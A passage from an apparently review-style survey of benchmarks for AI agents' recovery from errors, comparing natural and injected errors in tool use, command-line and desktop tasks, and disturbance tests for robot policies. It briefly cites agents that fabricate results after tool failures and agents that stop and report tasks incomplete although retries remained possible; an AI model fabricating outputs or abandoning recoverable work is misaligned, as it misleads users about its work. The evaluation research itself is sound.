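Noticing an error made little difference to success. Averaged across agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Many agents identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. However, the judge checked only the first three passages of reasoning for signs that the agent had noticed the error, so in some runs counted as unaware, the agent may have noticed it later.

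These low rates also reflect how the researchers selected the errors. Hu and colleagues define the cause of a failure as the earliest action the agent did not undo, which excludes every error the agent repaired. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, repairs 70 and fails because of the other 30. A benchmark built from its failures contains only those 30. If the agent repairs 6 of them on a second attempt, it scores 20%, although it repaired 70% of its errors the first time. Tests that resume failed runs therefore measure recovery from errors the agent has already missed once, and they understate how often agents correct themselves.

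### SecondChance

Dokme and colleagues collected natural errors in tool use for their benchmark SecondChance. Ten open models attempted 487 tasks, and a program flagged changes that departed from the expected result. After further checks, the researchers kept 129 errors and saved a checkpoint immediately after each. Of the 129 errors, 38 come from simulated telecom and banking customer service, 37 from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and 54 from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps. The errors come from both successful and failed runs, which reduces the selection problem.

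Before testing any agent, the researchers labeled each error by whether a fix exists:

- Demonstrated (57 errors): they carried out a fix from the checkpoint.
- Proven impossible (15 errors): the environment's code showed that no available operation could produce the correct state.
- Unknown (57 errors): they could establish neither.

Twelve models then continued from the checkpoints with four levels of help. At the first level, the agent received only the ordinary history. At the second, it also received a one-sentence notice that an earlier action had been a mistake. At the third, the notice named the action. The fourth added a repair plan, with a verified way to undo the error where one existed. This produced 5,760 continuations.

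The table gives the share of runs in which the agent corrected the error, followed by the share in which it recovered completely. For a complete recovery, the agent also had to finish the task without damaging protected data and tell the user, if there was one, about the error.

| Model | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% / 16% | 21% / 15% | 27% / 16% | 43% / 27% |
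| Gemma-4-31B | 3% / 3% | 4% / 4% | 3% / 3% | 16% / 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2% / 1% | 5% / 4% | 2% / 2% | 12% / 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 14% / 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 11% / 5% |

Out of 1,437 runs at each level, the models corrected 28 errors without help, 33 with a notice, 33 with the location and 151 with a plan. Most models evidently needed more help than being told that there was an error, or even where it was. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception in customer service, where its rate of complete recovery rose with each level of help, from 21% without help to 34% with a plan.

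The overall rates understate how well the models recover because they include errors that may be impossible to fix. No run corrected an error labeled impossible. On the 37 errors outside AppWorld with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 32% of runs without help and 54% when given a plan. Even on these errors, six of the 12 models recovered completely in fewer than 10% of runs when given a plan.

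Success on the task was a poor guide to recovery. Of 84 AppWorld runs that passed the benchmark's own test of success, 40 left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Conversely, with a plan, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 10 of the 38 customer-service errors but never met the customer's request.

With a plan, models corrected the error at some point in 84 runs on the Berkeley tasks, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. The researchers traced 30 of the original Berkeley runs step by step to find when a fix stopped being possible. In nine, the mistaken action itself made a fix impossible, so only prevention could have helped. In 14, a fix was still possible at the end of the run.

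SecondChance mostly measures how well a model recovers from another model's errors. The histories all come from the ten open models, so the two closed models, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini, always continued another model's work, and each open model usually did. The closed models also were not run on AppWorld, so their overall rates are only roughly comparable with the others.

### Other tests with borrowed errors

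In Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), five models, all now old, took over command-line tasks that a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, had failed. They succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% on the full benchmark from a clean start. Some of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, since the ones GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than average.

Comparing new agents by what they inherited avoids this problem. Agents did best when they inherited only the altered files and programs, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full list of actions. The list apparently misled these models more than it helped them find the mistake. Adding a faulty history to a damaged environment therefore makes the test harder, at least for models like these.

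The conference abstract *Recovery-Bench* compared five models. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score from a clean start but came third in recovery, where GPT-5 came first. *Recovery-Bench* concludes that resilience to errors left in the context is a distinct aspect of performance, but a change in ranking among five models is weak evidence for that.

Bu and colleagues built GUI-RobustEval from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. It has 1,216 test cases covering 11 types of error. Agents recovered less often when more steps had passed since the error. OpenCUA-32B completed 37.2% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 25.9% when it took over five steps after, while Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% and 33.5%. Mistakes in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than faulty clicks.

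General ability also affects how well an agent carries out a repair. GPT 5.1 noticed errors about equally often when it worked alone (33.9%) and when a second model, Jedi-7B, located the buttons and fields on the screen for it (34.6%). One step after the mistake, however, it completed 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B.

### Whether it matters who made the error

Agents scored higher on GUI-RobustEval than on CUA-Recovery, but its tasks are also shorter, so the scores don't show that borrowed errors are easier to recover from. To isolate the effect of an error's origin, a study would have to keep the error the same and change only where it came from, and none of these studies does. The experiments that moved a false claim from the model's reply to a user's message changed only who appeared to have made the claim.

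Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on examples of recovery and had it take over Kimi-K3's failed runs. From a clean start, the trained model completed 24.5% of the original tasks and Kimi-K3 completed 66.9%. But when they resumed right after Kimi-K3's mistakes, the trained model completed 16.6% and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. The trained model's lead disappeared when the two models took over 15 or more steps after the mistake. The trained model may have done better right after the mistakes because it didn't share Kimi-K3's misreading of the situation, or because it had practiced recovering. Without a test of the untrained model on the same failures, either explanation is possible.

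A crossed design would give a clearer answer. Two agents each resume from their own errors and from the other's, as in this invented example of recovery rates:

| | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 50% |
| Agent B | 30% | 20% |

The effect of ownership is the average advantage on the other agent's errors:

ownership effect = ½ × [(A on B's errors − A on its own) + (B on A's errors − B on its own)]

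Here it is ½ × (20 + 10) = 15 percentage points. A's greater ability cancels out because it is added once and subtracted once. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets of errors cancels out in the same way.

The result would still combine two causes. An agent may defend a mistake because it appears in its own history, or it may lack the skill that would have prevented the mistake. To separate these causes, the tester could rerun each agent on its own errors but present the earlier steps as another agent's work. If the agent then recovers more often, it was failing partly because it saw the mistakes as its own. If it doesn't, it probably can't recognize them regardless of who made them.

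### What training shows

If injected errors were good substitutes for natural ones, training a model to correct them should also help it correct its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. The researchers inserted wrong steps in a fifth of the training examples, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step.

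The injected errors were designed to resemble the models' own. For multiplication, the comparison used 100 natural errors per model, with 10,000 synthetic errors drawn for each. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared, digit for digit, among the synthetic ones.

The training still carried over poorly to natural errors. The researchers cut off solutions just after an error and let the trained models continue. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of synthetic errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognized 100% of synthetic errors and 78% of natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the synthetic errors and 40% of the natural ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. On Sudoku, it recognized 94% of synthetic errors and 8% of natural ones.

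The natural errors came from a twin of each model that had trained only on correct solutions, so they were not strictly the model's own. The gap is probably due to where the errors occur. A synthetic error is inserted at a random step, which is usually one the model can do correctly, so the model can detect that the written answer differs from its own. A natural error occurs where the model tends to go wrong, and there its own answer may match the error. Injected errors therefore need to match natural ones in location as well as in kind.

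These models are tiny and were trained on the synthetic errors, which probably exaggerates the gap. But a tester who used only injected errors would have judged Gemma 3 to be good at noticing mistakes.

Training on agents' mistakes works better than training on people's. Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples, mostly ordinary steps demonstrated by people. When 10,000 of the examples showed people reflecting on their own mistakes, the model recovered from 11.5% of the errors in GUI-RobustEval. When those 10,000 instead showed agents correcting agents' mistakes, it recovered from 19.5%. The two sets may also differ in how well they explain the corrections, so the source of the errors might not account for the whole gain.

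Hu and colleagues compared training on recovery examples with the same amount of training on successful runs. Before training, their model noticed 19.9% of its errors. Training on successful runs raised this to 23.6%, and training on recovery examples raised it to 35.2%. Even after training on recovery examples, the model recovered completely in only 1.9% of cases.

He et al. got a much larger improvement on their simpler tasks. During training, a stronger model picked out likely mistakes in the agent's own attempts and named a better action for each, along with actions for the next turn or two. They tested the result by replaying each of the 72 pivotal mistakes eight times per version of the agent, which gave 576 replays for each version.

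| Version of Qwen3-8B | Recoveries out of 576 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48 | 8.3% |
| Standard training with a teacher | 117 | 20.3% |
| Trained to avoid pivotal mistakes | 264 | 45.8% |
| Trained to avoid them and to recover | 419 | 72.7% |

The full method also raised the model's average success on ordinary ALFWorld tasks from 21.3% to 93.0%, so much of the gain in recovery may come from better general ability. The difference between the last two rows is better evidence that recovery itself can be taught.

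### What injection does better

Natural errors take a lot of work to collect and are hard to understand. Dokme and colleagues obtained 129 checkpoints from 4,568 runs and 1,886 candidate errors, and for 44% of those checkpoints they could not establish whether a fix exists. Hu and colleagues needed ten annotators to label their failures. A tester who plants an error knows when it entered, what the true value is and, with some care, how to repair it.

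Injection can also produce rare errors on demand, such as a lost payment confirmation, and give every agent the same one.

The strongest agents fail mainly on the hardest tasks, so a test built from each agent's own failures gives these agents the hardest errors to repair. In CUA-Recovery, any difference between GPT 5.5 and OpenCUA-72B therefore partly reflects which tasks each agent failed.

Many real faults come from outside the agent, as when a flight search returns an outdated time. A tester can inject the same kind of error, and it then matters whether real tools fail in that way. The difference between injected errors and the agent's own matters most when a tester writes a mistake into the agent's history and treats the result as a measure of self-correction.

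### Making injected errors more natural

The agent can supply the errors itself. A tester can pause a run at each step, have the agent propose several next actions, and choose a wrong one. Bu and colleagues use a similar method to find training examples. At each step, another model judges whether the proposed actions are correct, and the step's fragility is:

fragility = 1 − share of proposed actions that are correct

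If the agent proposes the right flight three times out of four, the fragility of that step is 0.25. The tester then actually makes one of the wrong bookings the agent proposed, and the agent continues from there. The mistake is in the agent's own words and occurs at a step where the agent sometimes goes wrong. The tester also picks the error before knowing how the agent will respond, which avoids selecting only errors that the agent failed to repair.

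Fragility is worth reporting with the recovery rate. At a fragility of 0.05, the agent would nearly always avoid the error itself and will probably catch it. At 0.95, it would make the same choice again, as Qwen3-8B did in ALFWorld. An agent that recovers well only from low-fragility errors may recover poorly from the mistakes it usually makes.

A tester can also design tasks that invite errors. When Hu and colleagues joined two tasks, they removed a value from the instructions so that the agent had to find it through earlier work. In the booking example, the passenger might ask to land in time for a meeting instead of before noon. The agent would have to look up the meeting in her calendar, and if it misread the entry, every later choice would depend on the mistake.

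A tester who needs particular errors can base their types and proportions on real runs. Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) did this in *ParaRecover* for agents that run several tool calls in parallel. They identified 14 error types, partly from real runs, and combined natural failures with injected errors of the same types in 10,626 test cases. Their main results pool the two sources, so they don't show whether agents handled the injected errors differently. The results do show that errors are harder to handle once they spread. On a 100-point scale for diagnosis and replanning, GPT-4o mini scored 42 when the error was in the latest round and 37 when errors had carried over from earlier rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69 and 67.

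Having a language model write the errors is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the errors were often implausible or came with a statement that they were mistakes. A tester who uses this method should remove such cases and let the agent work for several steps after the error before it encounters any evidence of it, since natural errors often surface late.

None of these measures guarantees that the injected errors are realistic enough, but a tester can check by running the same agents on a smaller set of natural errors. If the agents rank in the same order on both sets, the injected errors are good enough for choosing between agents, even if they overstate recovery rates.

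## What recovery rates studies report

Published recovery rates for AI agents range from 0% to 96%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests, so a rate means little unless the reader knows what errors the agents faced, what the study counted as recovery and which runs it included.

The table lists the main studies of language-model agents. In *PALADIN* (2025), Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues trained small models on examples of recovery from tool failures. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues blocked some of the tools that agents needed for retail tasks, such as looking up a refund. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), Sachin Gupta tested whether advice helps an agent after a tool fails. Aayush Gupta, a different researcher, wrote *ReliabilityBench*.

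| Study | Models and year | Fault | What counts as recovery | Runs counted, or baseline | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, *ToolMaze* | Nine, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; 2026 | Loud or quiet, temporary or permanent | A retry that works, another route, or stopping when no route exists | Runs that met the fault | 81% loud and temporary, 18% quiet and permanent |
| Aayush Gupta, *ReliabilityBench* | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o; 2025 | Timeouts, rate limits and faulty data | "Successful recovery", with no further definition | Error messages met | 81% and 67% for two agent designs |
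| Vuddanti and colleagues, *PALADIN* | Four open models, 8 to 32 billion parameters; 2025 | Simulated tool errors | GPT-5's judgment | Failures met | 22–50% untrained, 80–96% trained |
| Liu and colleagues, *PlanBench-XL* | GPT-5.4; 2026 | Blocked tools | Correct final answer | All tasks; 52% with nothing blocked | About 30% with one route left, 11% when it is the longest |
| Sachin Gupta, *AgentFaultBench* | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1; 2026 | Rate limits, server errors, false verification, lost permission | Right result, required steps and valid report | All runs, including clean and impossible ones | 34–66% with a neutral reminder |
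| Kraishan | Three pairs of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models; 2026 | Timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter or wrong value | Same final state as the model's own clean run | Two clean runs match 63% of the time | 40–60% |
| Chen, Su and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, math; 2026 | Wrong claim in the model's own thoughts | Naming the claim as wrong | Claims the model had already missed once | 0%, or 87% with a copy labeled as memory |
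| *AgentCheck* | Five agents, including DeepSeek V4 Pro; 2026 | One altered tool result | Acceptable handling, including an honest report of failure | 80 scenarios without an attacker | 49–85% |
| Sah and colleagues, *UndoBench* | Two small Llama models; 2026 | Lost confirmation of a change | Right final state, nothing missing or repeated | Pairs whose clean run succeeded | 47% |
| Rubey and colleagues | Three open models of about 30 billion parameters; 2026 | Damaged model weight | User's task completed | Runs with malformed tool calls | 3–26% |
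| Dokme and colleagues, *SecondChance* | Twelve, including GPT-6.1 Sol; 2026 | Natural errors | Error corrected, task finished, user told | All runs without help | 2% overall, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Hu and colleagues, *CUA-Recovery* | Six, including GPT 5.5; 2026 | The agent's own errors | Task completed in one of three attempts | Restarts of failed runs | 0–26% |

Similar recovery rates can mean different things. Kraishan's 60% after a timeout is close to the 63% agreement between two clean runs, so the timeout did little harm. The 47% in *UndoBench* covers only pairs whose clean run succeeded, so the lost confirmation ruined more than half of the runs that would probably have succeeded.

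### Loud and quiet faults

*ToolMaze* gives the clearest evidence on loudness because it puts each kind of fault into the same tasks. Zhu and colleagues wrote 270 simulated tools and had language models build 400 tasks from them, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. Each task has a clean version and four faulted versions, one for each combination of loud or quiet and temporary or permanent faults.

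The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent encountered the fault. An agent recovers if it retries successfully after a temporary fault, takes another route, or stops when no route exists. It doesn't have to finish the task. The table gives the average over nine models, all of which were warned that tools might fail.

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Quiet | 27.7% | 17.6% |

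The paper's abstract reports that the recovery rate falls by around 37% from loud to quiet faults, but this figure is in percentage points. It is the average of a 53.75-point gap for temporary faults and a 20.54-point gap for permanent ones, which comes to 37.15. The average recovery rate drops from 59.8% to 22.6%, a relative fall of 62%.

Zhu and colleagues told the model that wrote these quiet faults to make each error obvious without any outside check, for instance by giving a negative price or a count of ten beside an empty list. Agents might do even worse with a believable error, like a landing time that is wrong by a few hours.

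*PlanBench-XL* supports the finding with a different design. Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools each time and changed only how the replacements behaved. A replacement could return an error message, return a useless value (such as a refund status of "tuna") or do a related but different job. All four models compared scored lowest with the useless values. In that condition, agents also tried to reuse values from unreliable tools in 12.0% of tool calls, compared with 9.7% when the replacements returned errors.

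Agents fail to recover from quiet faults partly because they don't look for them. *ToolMaze* tested a warning that told agents to consider whether a result had all its fields and made sense. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate on quiet temporary faults rose from 8% to 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 5% to 30%. These models could evidently spot many of the errors once they had a reason to check.

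Kraishan's similar instruction had no clear effect, perhaps because the wrong values were less obvious or the models were weaker. The clean runs in *ToolMaze* used the ordinary instructions, so the study doesn't show whether warned agents reject good results more often.

### Retries, other routes and extra turns

If repeating a call solves the problem, even a weak agent can have a high recovery rate. In one of Sachin Gupta's experiments, GPT-4o mini hit a rate limit of one or five seconds while working in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The model fully succeeded in 21 of 48 runs under the ordinary rules, and in 46 of 48 when the software automatically retried the failed call once. When the server instead rejected the first three attempts to change anything, one retry was not enough, and the model succeeded in none of 24 runs.

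The high rates in *ReliabilityBench* have a similar explanation. The errors it counts are mainly timeouts and rate limits, which usually clear on a retry. The tasks are also short, averaging two to five tool calls in clean runs, depending on the type of task. Agents that alternated reasoning with actions recovered from 38 of 47 errors, and agents that also wrote critiques of their own failures recovered from 35 of 52. Aayush Gupta concludes that the simpler design copes better, but the difference could be due to chance with so few errors. The evidence that rate limits do the most harm is also weak, since 75 of 80 runs passed with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts.

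After a permanent fault, an agent has to find another way to do the task, and recovery depends on how easy one is to find. Without a warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from loud permanent faults in *ToolMaze* 68% of the time when a simple substitute existed and 38% of the time when it had to replace one chain of tools with another. When no alternative existed and the right response was to stop, it recovered 14% of the time without the warning and 45% with it.

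Recovery is also harder when the remaining route is longer. In *PlanBench-XL*, agents can't see all 1,665 tools at once and have to search for the ones they need. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the 327 tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when a single working route remained, and 11.36% when only the longest route remained. Even if it could solve all of that last group in a clean run too, its conditional recovery rate would be 22%.

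Liu and colleagues looked at tool calls that made no progress in failed runs with blocked tools. Before 71.1% of those calls, the agent had already found at least one tool that would have moved it forward.

A permanent fault that produces an error message can reduce success more than a fault that produces none. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, denied permissions reduced success more than partial data did. The error message made the problem clear, but the agent still didn't have the file.

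Extra turns help if the agent can work out how to use them. In Sachin Gupta's experiment with rate limits, a message offering GPT-4o mini one more turn worked as well as the automatic retry, with 46 successes in 48 runs. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though the message implied that their answer was wrong. Gupta's GitLab agents mostly had to repeat a call, while the retail agents in *PlanBench-XL* had to find a new route.

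Neither experiment changes the step limit. The limit is 15 tool calls in Kraishan's study, 25 steps in *ToolMaze* and 100 turns in *PlanBench-XL*. These differences probably affect the recovery rates, but the studies don't show by how much.

### Whether the error reaches the answer

An agent can also succeed because the error never affects its answer. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents tried to solve math problems after a tool returned a corrupted result. Across three setups, they succeeded in 126 of the 128 runs in which they checked the result and in 17 of the 36 runs in which they didn't.

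The study splits the success rate into these two parts:

success rate = share that check × success with a check + share that don't × success without one

Two agents can therefore have the same overall rate even if one checks its results and the other is lucky. The difference between checked and unchecked runs doesn't prove that checking caused the successes, because agents may check more on easier problems. In one setup, agents repeated the same call after the corrupted result in 11 of 55 runs. The corruption was temporary, so they received the true value whether or not they had noticed the error.

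Where a tester puts the fault probably explains some of the differences between studies. *ToolMaze* and *PlanBench-XL* both target tools on a route to the solution, and both find low success with quiet faults, but the wrong values Kraishan injected often left the final state unchanged. None of the studies in the table varies the fault's location alone, so it is a less certain explanation than loudness or the need for another route.

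### How the criterion changes the rate

In *ToolMaze*, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B completed 42% of tasks both in clean runs and in runs with a loud temporary fault. Its recovery rate for that fault was higher, at 78%, because a run counts as recovered once the agent gets past the fault, even if it later fails for another reason. The completion rate is more useful to an operator estimating how many customers will get their booking, and the recovery rate to a developer checking whether the agent handles timeouts.

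A strict criterion can make recovery look worse than it is. In *AgentFaultBench*, agents had to read some files, create one specified record, write a report, verify their work and end with a message in a fixed format. GPT-4.1 with the neutral reminder left GitLab in the correct state in 134 of 202 runs (66%), but met all the requirements in only 67 of 200 (34%). Many of its failures had nothing to do with recovery, since even without a fault it met every requirement in only 17 of 32 runs, though it reached the correct state in all 32.

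The recovery rate also depends on which runs are counted. A sixth of the runs in that comparison had no fault, and another sixth included a loss of permission that made full success impossible. With the neutral reminder, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 66% of all runs, or about 74% when both groups are left out.

### Training and advice

Training can raise recovery rates considerably, at least on the kinds of error it covers. Vuddanti and colleagues created more than 50,000 training examples by injecting failures into recorded runs and having GPT-5 write the recoveries. They also gave the trained agent a list of over 55 known failures. When a tool failed, the agent looked up the most similar failure and followed the action recommended for it, such as waiting before a retry after a timeout.

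Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86% according to the paper's abstract, or to 89.68% according to its results table. The rate almost quadrupled, so the 66% that the paper calls a relative improvement is also a difference in percentage points.

Without the list, the trained model recovered from 61.4% of failures, so training accounts for only part of the gain. An untrained agent that usually had access to a set of suitable recovery actions reached 76.3%, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in knowing what to do. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the runs against expected strategies, so the scores partly measure whether the agent did what GPT-5 would recommend.

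The evidence that the skill carries over to new failures is unclear. For all four models, the paper's recovery rates for errors outside the list match those in its main table to the first decimal place. Separate tests would rarely agree so closely.

Advice can also make agents worse. In its main comparison, *AgentFaultBench* sent one of two messages to an agent that tried to finish without completing the required steps. A neutral message offered another turn. A guided message listed the unfinished steps and told the agent how to proceed, including to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked.

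| Model | Guided succeeded, neutral failed | Neutral succeeded, guided failed | Change with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 20 | −8.33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 8 | 0.00 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 points |

Some runs of the two GPT-4.1 models have unknown outcomes, so those results are inconclusive. For GPT-4.1, the change over all planned runs could be anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11 points.

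All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved short rate limits. The agent still had its tools and could have tried again, but it made no further calls and reported the task as incomplete. The instruction about blocked steps may have encouraged it to give up, although the experiment didn't test that instruction separately from the rest of the message. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, also did worse with guidance. Its success rate fell by 7.91 percentage points, with 17 losses and no gains. All 17 losses occurred when the server rejected several calls in a row.

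Sachin Gupta later tested a revised policy that told the agent what had happened and advised it on the next step. GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, up from 72 with neutral feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model showed no change because they already completed every recoverable case observed. Some of GPT-4o mini's gains came from being given record numbers that the software had received but the agent had not, so the result doesn't show that advice alone helped.

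Guidance that matches the fault has raised pass rates elsewhere. On *ToolMaze*, Woo and colleagues changed the software that runs the model so that it presented loud errors differently and added advice about what to do next. Qwen3-8B's pass rate on temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%, and Llama 3.3 70B's pass rate on permanent faults rose from 28% to 48%.

### Model size and strength

Zhu and colleagues found that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than basic task execution. The finding is based on six open models. They fitted one straight line to the models' clean success rates and another to their overall recovery rates, both against the logarithm of model size. For every tenfold increase in size, clean success rose by 17.85 percentage points and recovery by 4.88, a ratio of 3.66.

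Six models are too few for such a precise ratio, and they come from four developers whose training methods differ. The three Qwen models have 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, but they solved 42.25%, 41.5% and 42% of tasks in clean runs. The upward trend in clean success therefore comes largely from other developers' models, such as GLM-5.1 (75.75%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (69.75%), which may be better for reasons besides size. Recovery also started lower, so the difference is proportionally smaller.

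Iannillo and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly by comparing the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of the open model gpt-oss in the same agent software. When faults were injected, the larger model did not keep a larger share of the task score it achieved without faults. It also finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% versus 95.6%), though that difference could be due to chance. Most of the faults were permanent, and some may have been impossible for even a stronger model to recover from, which could hide an advantage of the larger model.

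Even with the warning in *ToolMaze*, recovery rates varied between models. MiniMax-M2.7 recovered from 10% of quiet temporary faults and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 55%. Some differences between models may come from the test software, however. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reused the benchmark and found a flaw in its agent loop. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the loop ran only the first but kept them all in the history, so the model later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. This could have lowered the scores of models that tend to write several calls at once.

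### How well the evidence holds up

Several studies with different tasks find that agents notice or recover from quiet faults less often than loud ones. More than one study finds that agents recover more often when a retry can clear the fault, and more than one finds that telling an agent the right next step helps it recover.

Other findings each rest on a single study, including the ratio of 3.66, the advantage of simpler agent designs in *ReliabilityBench* and the steep fall when only the longest route remains. The harm from guided messages appears with two models from different generations, but on closely related tasks in one benchmark.

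Little of the evidence covers the strongest models of late 2026. *PALADIN*, *ReliabilityBench* and the main comparison in *AgentFaultBench* tested only older or smaller models. The strongest models in *ToolMaze* were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The few newer results depend heavily on the test. GPT-6.1 Sol completed every recoverable case observed in the later GitLab experiments, where the instructions supplied the exact text to write. It recovered completely from the natural errors in *SecondChance* in only 16% of unaided runs. In Li's tests of lost confirmations, the results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 depended on whether an immediate check could reveal what had happened.

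## Testing recovery in robots by disturbing the scene

A tester can also introduce an error by moving a mug while a robot reaches for it. The agent here is a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy produces a short series of movements, the robot carries them out, and the policy then uses new images to produce the next series.

Developers train most of these policies on recordings of successful demonstrations. Suppose a policy learned to put a mug in a cabinet from recordings in which every grasp held. If the mug slips, the camera shows a mug on its side and an empty gripper moving toward the cabinet, a scene that appears in none of the recordings. The robot's next movement may then be wrong too, and take it further from anything in the recordings. Recovery also depends on where the mug ends up, because the robot can't pick up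 a mug that has rolled out of reach.

### Ways to disturb a robot

Most of these tests run in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one arm, or RoboTwin, a similar set for two arms. Three studies illustrate the main disturbances: *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026), *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim et al., 2026) and *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo et al., 2026).

| Disturbance | How the software applies it | Study |
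|---|---|---|
| Moved object | Shifts the target by 12 cm, or by 1 to 6 cm | Zhang, Liu and colleagues; Shin and colleagues |
| Shifted gripper | Moves the gripper 4 to 10 cm off course | Shin and colleagues |
| Knocked arm | Applies a random twist to all seven joints for five steps | Zhang, Liu and colleagues |
| Dropped object | Opens the gripper while it carries something | Zhang, Liu and colleagues |
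| Failed grasp | Holds the gripper open for about a second as it tries to close | Liufu and colleagues |
| Tipped object | Tilts the target by 70 to 100 degrees | Shin and colleagues |
| New instruction | Changes the text midway, for instance to name a cube of another color | Zhang, Liu and colleagues |

Other disturbances affect the robot's commands instead of the objects. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the software can repeat the robot's last command or replay an outdated series of movements. For disturbances that do move an object, *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) compares a jump to the new place in one step with a slide over 40 steps, and treats the slide as the harder case.

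A disturbance must be large enough to matter but leave the task physically possible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues sample a new knock if the first pushes any object more than 15 cm or turns it more than 20 degrees. They also reject a new position if the object would touch another object or lie beyond the arm's reach. Shin and colleagues exclude cases where the object leaves the workspace, breaks or is mostly hidden.

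Even a reachable object may be impossible to grasp. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured this with 900 grasps planned by software that was given the location of everything in the scene. The planned grasps picked up a moka pot 58% of the time when it stood upright and 36% when it lay on its side. A book in the wrong orientation was too wide for the gripper. Some failures after an object is tipped over may therefore be weak evidence about the policy.

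A disturbance can also change the right outcome. In one task from *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), a robot must put a doll on an empty plate or, if there is none, in an empty bowl. The tester drops something onto the plate while the robot is placing the doll, so the scorer has to count the bowl as correct.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues time disturbances to each policy's speed, because a disturbance at a fixed time would occur during one policy's approach and after another's grasp. They measure how long each stage takes in undisturbed runs of the same policy, then disturb the scene 30%, 55% or 75% of the way through the stage. If the gripper comes within 6 cm of the target before then, the software moves or tips the object immediately, so that the disturbance still precedes contact.

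### The LIBERO-Recovery protocol

Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *HELM*, give a protocol short enough to state exactly:

1. Take one of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Long, which have five or six subgoals each, such as picking up a mug or placing it in a cabinet.
2. Choose a subgoal boundary at random, from number 2 to number K − 1 in a task with K subgoals.
3. With equal probability, either displace an object by a random amount of up to 5 cm along each of the three axes, or flip the gripper's state, so that a closed gripper opens and an open one closes.
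4. Give no visible signal that anything has happened.
5. Count a recovery only if the robot completes the whole task.

The test ran each policy 300 times with disturbances for each of three random seeds. OpenVLA, an open robot policy, completed 58.4% of undisturbed tasks and 12.3% of disturbed ones. HELM adds three parts to OpenVLA: a memory of earlier scenes, a model that predicts whether the next movement will fail, and a controller that tries to return the robot to an earlier state. HELM completed 81.5% of undisturbed tasks and 54.2% of disturbed ones. Disturbances cut HELM's success rate by about a third and OpenVLA's by about four-fifths, so HELM's greater general ability can't explain its whole lead on disturbed tasks.

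The protocol's disturbances vary widely in how hard they are to recover from. Flipping a closed gripper makes it drop whatever it holds, but after an empty open gripper is flipped, the policy may only need to open it again. The vertical displacement can also be downward, which would push an object into the table, and the protocol has no rule for rejecting such displacements. A tester who reuses the protocol should report the two disturbances separately and add checks like those of Zhang, Liu and colleagues.

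### RoboRecover: one error, many policies

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, let every policy continue from the same errors. Their 2,000 cases, half in RoboTwin and half in LIBERO, come from three sources:

- Natural cases come from policies' own failed runs. Three annotators watched each run and marked the point where it settled into failure. They discarded errors that the policy later corrected.
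- In action-perturbed cases, software added random noise to the arm's movements in all three directions during the first 150 steps, then let the policy carry on undisturbed.
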